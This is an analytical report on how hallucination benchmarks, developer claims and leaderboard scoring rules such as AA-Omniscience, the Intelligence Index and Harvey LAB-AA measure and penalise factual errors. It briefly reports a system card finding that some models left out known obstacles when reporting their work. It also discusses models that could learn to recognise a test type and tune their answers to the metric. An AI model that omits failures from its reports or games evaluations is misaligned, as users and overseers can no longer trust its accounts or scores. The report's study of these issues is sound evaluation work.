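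Factual knowledge probably tends to rise with general capability, while how often a model declines to answer when it doesn't know depends much more on what the developer trains for. If so, general scores are a fair guide to how many questions a model will get right, but they don't reliably show whether it will decline the rest or answer them wrongly. A factual test adds the most information when two models have similar general scores, which is also when buyers most need help choosing.

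### When factual tests disagree

Different tests can rank the same models differently, which makes it hard to choose a model by its factual scores. For example, Tom's Hardware reports Google's claim that Carbon "cuts unsupported claims in its responses twice as much" as its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, which probably means that Carbon makes about half as many. But Artificial Analysis reports a lower hallucination rate for Argon, at 4% compared with 11% for Carbon.

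Both can be true. An unsupported claim is usually one the model can't back up from its sources, so Google's figure may describe work with documents or search, whereas AA-Omniscience tests memory alone. Carbon could stick more closely to a contract it is given and still guess a little more often at the date of a court case. If so, a law firm that always supplies the documents should give more weight to Google's measure, once Google has published enough detail for outsiders to check it.

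The Tom's Hardware headline also calls Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate". The article bases this on Carbon's net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate and fewer wrong answers than Carbon.

The ranking of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also depended on the test. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.1 came second on the net score, well ahead of GPT-5. But OpenAI's own test ranked GPT-5 above GPT-5.1, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*. OpenAI used thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access look for errors.

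| OpenAI's ChatGPT-style prompts | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Ordinary prompts contain fewer questions that a model has to decline, so GPT-5.1's caution may have helped it less there. The gap in incorrect claims is also less than half a percentage point, and a grader could produce that by making slightly more mistakes on one model's style of writing. These are second-hand figures, and OpenAI chose the prompts and the grader.

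Error rates vary across tests even more than model rankings do. GPT-5.2 Thinking made incorrect claims 0.8% of the time on OpenAI's prompts, but with web search it failed 38.2% of the checks on average in HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult conversations with citations. Most of that difference probably comes from HalluHard's harder questions and stricter marking. GPT-5.2 has no single hallucination rate. Someone asking for a recipe should expect a rate closer to 0.8%, while a researcher asking for references in a narrow field should expect one closer to 38.2%.

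Hallucination rates sometimes differ only because they use different denominators. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports the accuracy and hallucination rate of two versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. The August 2025 version had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%, and the October version had 44% and 52%. The pairs add up to 95% and 96%, so OpenAI almost certainly divides by all the questions. If it divided by only the questions the model didn't get right, as Artificial Analysis does, the October version's hallucination rate would be 52/56, or 93%, for the same answers.

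Those figures also show a newer version doing slightly worse. OpenAI was reporting on an update to how GPT-5 handles sensitive conversations, such as those about a user's mental health. Training the model to talk differently about distress may also have made it slightly more likely to guess at obscure facts, though a change of two or three points could have other causes.

### What developers report about their own models

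If OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are reliable, they are good evidence that stronger models make fewer errors. In September 2026 the company published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the announcement to track those numbers in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

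| Copy of OpenAI's announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

Astra beats Sol by seven or eight points in every version, so the changes don't affect the ranking. But the relative improvement looks larger in the second version, where Astra hallucinates about a fifth as often as Sol, than in the first, where it hallucinates about a third as often.

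OpenAI told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That much variation is reasonable on a test where models score around 50%, but when the rate is only 4.2%, two points is nearly half of the result.

Chance alone could explain the change if the test has few enough questions, but OpenAI hasn't made the number clear. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card omits it and gives hardly any detail about the test. With 500 questions, each marked once, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way. With 5,000, the margin would be about half a point, and a fall to 2% would need an explanation other than chance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, thinks late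 changes are normal but wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

Developers also often publish relative reductions, which are hard to interpret without the starting rate. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of company claims and their sources, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction in inaccurate claims was 37.3%.

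These figures are consistent with the 86% from AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis measured that rate on GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, while Instant is a faster variant that OpenAI made the default in ChatGPT. A model can also make half as many errors as its predecessor and still guess whenever it lacks the answer. But readers who saw only one of the two results would judge GPT-5.5 very differently depending on which one they saw.

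OpenAI made a bigger claim in November 2026. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra for legal work, had 95% fewer material hallucinations per assignment than Claude Opus 5.5 on Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal tasks. If Opus averaged two per assignment, Astra for Law would average one in every ten assignments, and a lawyer would notice the difference. If Opus averaged one in every ten assignments, the same 95% reduction would spare a lawyer only about one hallucination in every eleven assignments.

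Astra for Law also comes with its own legal search index and instructions for legal writing, so the comparison isn't quite between two models. LAB-AA looks for hallucinations by checking the work against each task's source documents, so it measures grounding rather than recall. A law firm may well care more about grounding, but the comparison doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra can recall more law than Opus 5.5, or that it declines to answer more often when it lacks the answer.

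A test for invented facts can miss omissions that mislead a user. The Polish news site GeekWeek reports in *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* that the GPT-6.2 model in ChatGPT hallucinates considerably less than before. But the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. If a model repairs a program and doesn't mention that one part still fails, a count of false claims would not include that omission.

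## Making factual errors count in the main leaderboards

A leaderboard can make factual errors affect a model's rank by deducting points for them inside a benchmark, by adding a factual score to its combined index, or by giving a task zero if the response contains a serious falsehood. Each method is already in use on some leaderboards, though seldom in their reasoning and coding tests.

### Deducting points inside a benchmark

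The simplest change is to subtract a point for each wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience's net score does. Any benchmark with short answers could do the same once its judge model marks "I don't know" separately from an error.

Longer tasks need a different kind of deduction. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, grades each reply against a list of items written by physicians, some of which carry negative points. Suppose the positive items for one conversation total 20 points, and a reply earns 15 of them but also meets an item worth −5, such as telling the patient to stop a medicine they need. The reply scores (15 − 5)/20, or 50%, instead of 75%. A false statement that no item covers doesn't affect the score.

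ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs on 59 computer system failures, penalizes models for naming components that did not cause a failure. A model scores zero if it misses any component that did. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes. If a failure had two causes and the model names both plus two other components, it scores 50%. Guessing can still raise a model's score. If a model is sure of one cause and suspects a second, naming the second improves its score on average whenever the chance that it is a cause is greater than one in three.

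### The factual part of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks into a score out of 100. In version 5.0.1, from November 2026, AA-Omniscience accounts for 15 of those points. Accuracy (A) is worth 10, and one minus the hallucination rate (H) is worth 5:

factual points = 10A + 5(1 − H)

The table compares this rule with an index that gave all 15 points to accuracy. Both columns are calculated from the published weights and the results for the four models compared earlier. Artificial Analysis does not publish these scores.

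| Model | All 15 points for accuracy | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.2 | 9.6 |

Fable 5.1 falls from first to last. Its 1.5-point lead over Carbon becomes a 1.9-point deficit, a change of 3.4 points on an index where the top models are often a point apart. The rule also favours cautious models more than the net score does, since Argon and Fable 5.1 tie on the net score but Argon leads by more than a point under the rule.

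The index has no comparable check on longer work. In its largest knowledge-work test, AA-Briefcase, which is worth 15 points, models produce reports, spreadsheets and other business documents. The judges that mark this work against a rubric see only the submission, and they are told not to fail an item merely because they can't check a cited source. The judge for GDP.pdf, a set of questions about long documents, doesn't see the documents either. Both tests can catch an error that the rubric covers, but they will usually miss any other false statement.

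### When another guess pays

The index's rule also determines how confident a model should be before it answers an AA-Omniscience question. Let W be the share of all questions answered wrongly, so that H = W/(1 − A). Dividing the factual points by 5 gives

2A + 1 − W/(1 − A)

Now suppose the model answers a few questions that it would have declined, each with probability p of being right.

1. Each extra answer raises A by p on average, so the first term rises by 2p.
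2. It also raises W by 1 − p on average.
3. A right answer removes a question from the denominator of H. Together with the extra wrong answers, this raises H by (1 − p + pH)/(1 − A).

(All three changes are per extra answer, as a share of the questions.) The guess pays when the gain is larger than the loss:

2p > (1 − p + pH)/(1 − A)

Multiplying by (1 − A) and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1/(2(1 − A) + 1 − H)

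The break-even confidence is 1/1.7, or about 59%, for a model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 10%. The same calculation gives 50% for Argon, 58% for Carbon and 83% for Opus 5.5. Under the net score, the break-even confidence is 50% for every model.

For Fable 5.1 the formula gives about 105%, so even an answer certain to be correct would slightly lower its score. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 10. If it answered one of those 10 correctly, the gain in accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, even though it made no extra errors, and that would subtract 0.11 points.

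The loss is tiny, and correcting one of the 22 wrong answers would still raise the score, but the rule has a fault that is easy to fix. If the 5 points depended on wrong answers as a share of all questions, a right answer could never lower the score, and the break-even confidence would be one-third for every model. Fable 5.1 and Carbon would then have almost the same score, at 10.7 and 10.6.

### Zero for a material hallucination

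Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, wrote the 120 private tasks in Harvey LAB-AA. In a typical task, a model reads the contracts in a company sale and reports which ones the change of ownership would affect. Each task's rubric has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria.

The first version of the test penalized hallucinations only when the rubric caught them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led at launch in July by passing every criterion on 14.2% of tasks. When Harvey asked legal experts to choose between two otherwise thorough pieces of work, hallucinations were one of the main factors in their choice. Version 1.1 therefore gives a task zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an error that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

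In the first stage of the check, a judge model lists statements that look false and quotes the evidence. In the second, another judge tries to refute each alleged error using the documents, then upholds, dismisses or merges the allegations and grades their severity. Minor errors are reported but not scored. If the work passes this check, its score is the share of a three-judge panel that found it met every criterion.

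The second stage matters because, with a gate, one wrongly flagged claim gives the whole report a zero. If the checker wrongly flags one claim in 1,000, about one in ten perfect reports of 100 claims would get zero. A sceptical second judge reduces that risk, but it will also dismiss some real hallucinations.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* shows the share of criteria passed before the gate and the final score after it. These are some of the results from late 2026:

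| Model | Criteria passed, before the gate | Material hallucinations per task | Final score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% | 10 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% | 4 |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% | 11 |

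Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed more criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but came tenth. The two percentages don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the final score also requires every criterion to pass. The leaderboard doesn't show how often each model passed every criterion before the gate was applied, and the July figures can't be used instead because the tasks and judges have changed. But the hallucination counts limit how large the effect could be. Astra for Law had 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so it can have lost at most three or four points to the gate, and its low score comes almost entirely from missed criteria. Muse Spark probably lost far more, because fewer than one in five of its reports would be free of hallucinations if they were spread at random.

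Artificial Analysis used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to check for hallucinations. Among the top fifteen entries, all eight from OpenAI have between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the other seven have between 0.36 and 1.68. OpenAI's models may hallucinate much less, or a checker from the same family may miss some of their errors. Artificial Analysis tested its rubric panel for favouritism and found little, but that panel has judges from three companies. Repeating the hallucination check with another company's model would help to settle the question.

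The gate also covers less than its name suggests. It checks only for contradictions of the case documents, content wrongly attributed to them, and specific claims about the case that have no basis in them. It does not check citations of statutes and court decisions, so a model could invent a precedent and pass.

MLCR-AA applies a similar rule to medicine. Models answer questions about long synthetic patient records, and a response passes only if at least two of three judges find it both complete and accurate. A response is inaccurate if any claim in it contradicts the record, even on a point the question didn't ask about. This rule is stricter than the legal gate because it doesn't exempt minor errors, but it is looser about invented facts. If a model writes that a patient smokes and the record doesn't mention smoking, the response can still count as accurate, whereas the legal check could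 flag a comparable invention. MLCR-AA gives some credit for admitting ignorance, since a complete answer must name any gap in the records that affects the conclusion.

Neither gate gives a model a reason to decline a whole task. A model that abandons a legal task gets zero, the same as one that makes up a clause. A model therefore still has an incentive to guess any fact the rubric requires, because leaving it out fails the task anyway. Elsewhere in the report, the gate rewards leaving out a doubtful claim.

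### Who has changed the scoring

Artificial Analysis has gone further than most since Kalai and colleagues called in September 2025 for the main leaderboards to count factual errors. When it added AA-Omniscience to its index, it also dropped MMLU-Pro, an exam that rewards guessing.

Some newer tests in the Artificial Analysis index give no credit when a model fails in certain ways. AutomationBench-AA, added in September 2026, gives a model no credit for an office task if it breaks something that was in order at the start. FrontierCode 2.0 gives zero to code that fails any essential check. These rules penalize harmful actions and bad code, but not false statements the model makes about them.

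Most of the index still scores errors and abstentions the same way. HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, requires a confidence score with every answer, but this doesn't affect the benchmark result, and "I don't know" gets no credit. The two Terminal-Bench tests and the physics test CritPt are graded pass or fail. In several tests with longer tasks, including AA-Briefcase, the model can give up on a task, but the instructions tell it not to do so "to escape difficulty".

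The FACTS suite and Scale Labs' ranking for Humanity's Last Exam still give no credit for declining to answer. Harvey's legal benchmark has no common scoring rule. Vals AI runs it under Harvey's own grading protocol and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

Developers have mostly added factual results, such as OpenAI's hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, alongside their other scores. These results are useful, but they don't change the reasoning and coding scores. Kalai and colleagues asked for a stated confidence target in the prompts for those tests, but no major developer appears to have added one. The Intelligence Index, however, includes 5 points for not hallucinating, so hallucinations affect the score developers quote from it.

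### Objections

The weights of 10 and 5 are arbitrary. Artificial Analysis doesn't derive them from the harm that errors do, and a hospital would surely want different ones. But a score based on accuracy alone gives errors a weight of zero, which is harder to defend. If the 15 points are divided differently, Carbon stays ahead of Fable 5.1 as long as the hallucination component gets more than about 2.2 of them. That result is fairly robust to the weights, but much less so to the choice of denominator.

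A second worry is that penalties will make models too cautious. A program that declined every question would get all 5 points for not hallucinating, while a weak model with 20% accuracy and an 80% hallucination rate would get only 3 points for accuracy and not hallucinating combined. This is a flaw in the component, but it has little effect on the leading models, because accuracy is worth twice as much and the program would earn nothing on the coding and science tests. A developer trying to raise its index score therefore has no reason to make a model refuse everything.

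The concern that developers will tune models to the metric is harder to answer. AA-Omniscience tells models that declining is better than being wrong, while HLE-Diamond asks for an answer in a fixed format and gives no credit for declining. A model could learn to decline when unsure under the first prompt and guess under the second, and do well on both without becoming more careful for its users. Private questions prevent a model from memorising the answers but not from recognising the type of test. Penalising wrong answers in many benchmarks, with varied prompt wording, would make such tuning less rewarding.

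Cost is a weaker objection to the gates than it seems. With about 55 criteria per task and three judges, Harvey LAB-AA already needs roughly 20,000 verdicts for each model, and the hallucination check adds two more stages to each of the 120 tasks. Running Claude Fable 5.2 on the tasks costs about $4,800 before any marking. Having people check that the judges are right is the more serious expense. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judge models for three benchmarks in August and updated a fourth, most models moved by less than a point on the index, but one gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between many neighbouring models.

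Finally, a reader might reasonably prefer separate scores to a better total. Raschka's (2026) online gallery of model designs lists four category scores beside each model's total when the data are available. Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 does not show that it scores 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. The gallery's "General" category mixes factual recall, caution and exam questions, so it would need splitting again to show how often a model makes things up.

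People misread separate scores. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, for example, wrongly defines AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate as a share of all answers. Many readers will also look only at the total, so a total that doesn't account for errors will keep rewarding models that make them.

Leaderboards can publish a model's material hallucinations beside its final score, as Harvey LAB-AA does. Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra have almost equal final scores there, at 8.9% and 8.6%, but Muse Spark makes roughly fifty times as many material hallucinations.
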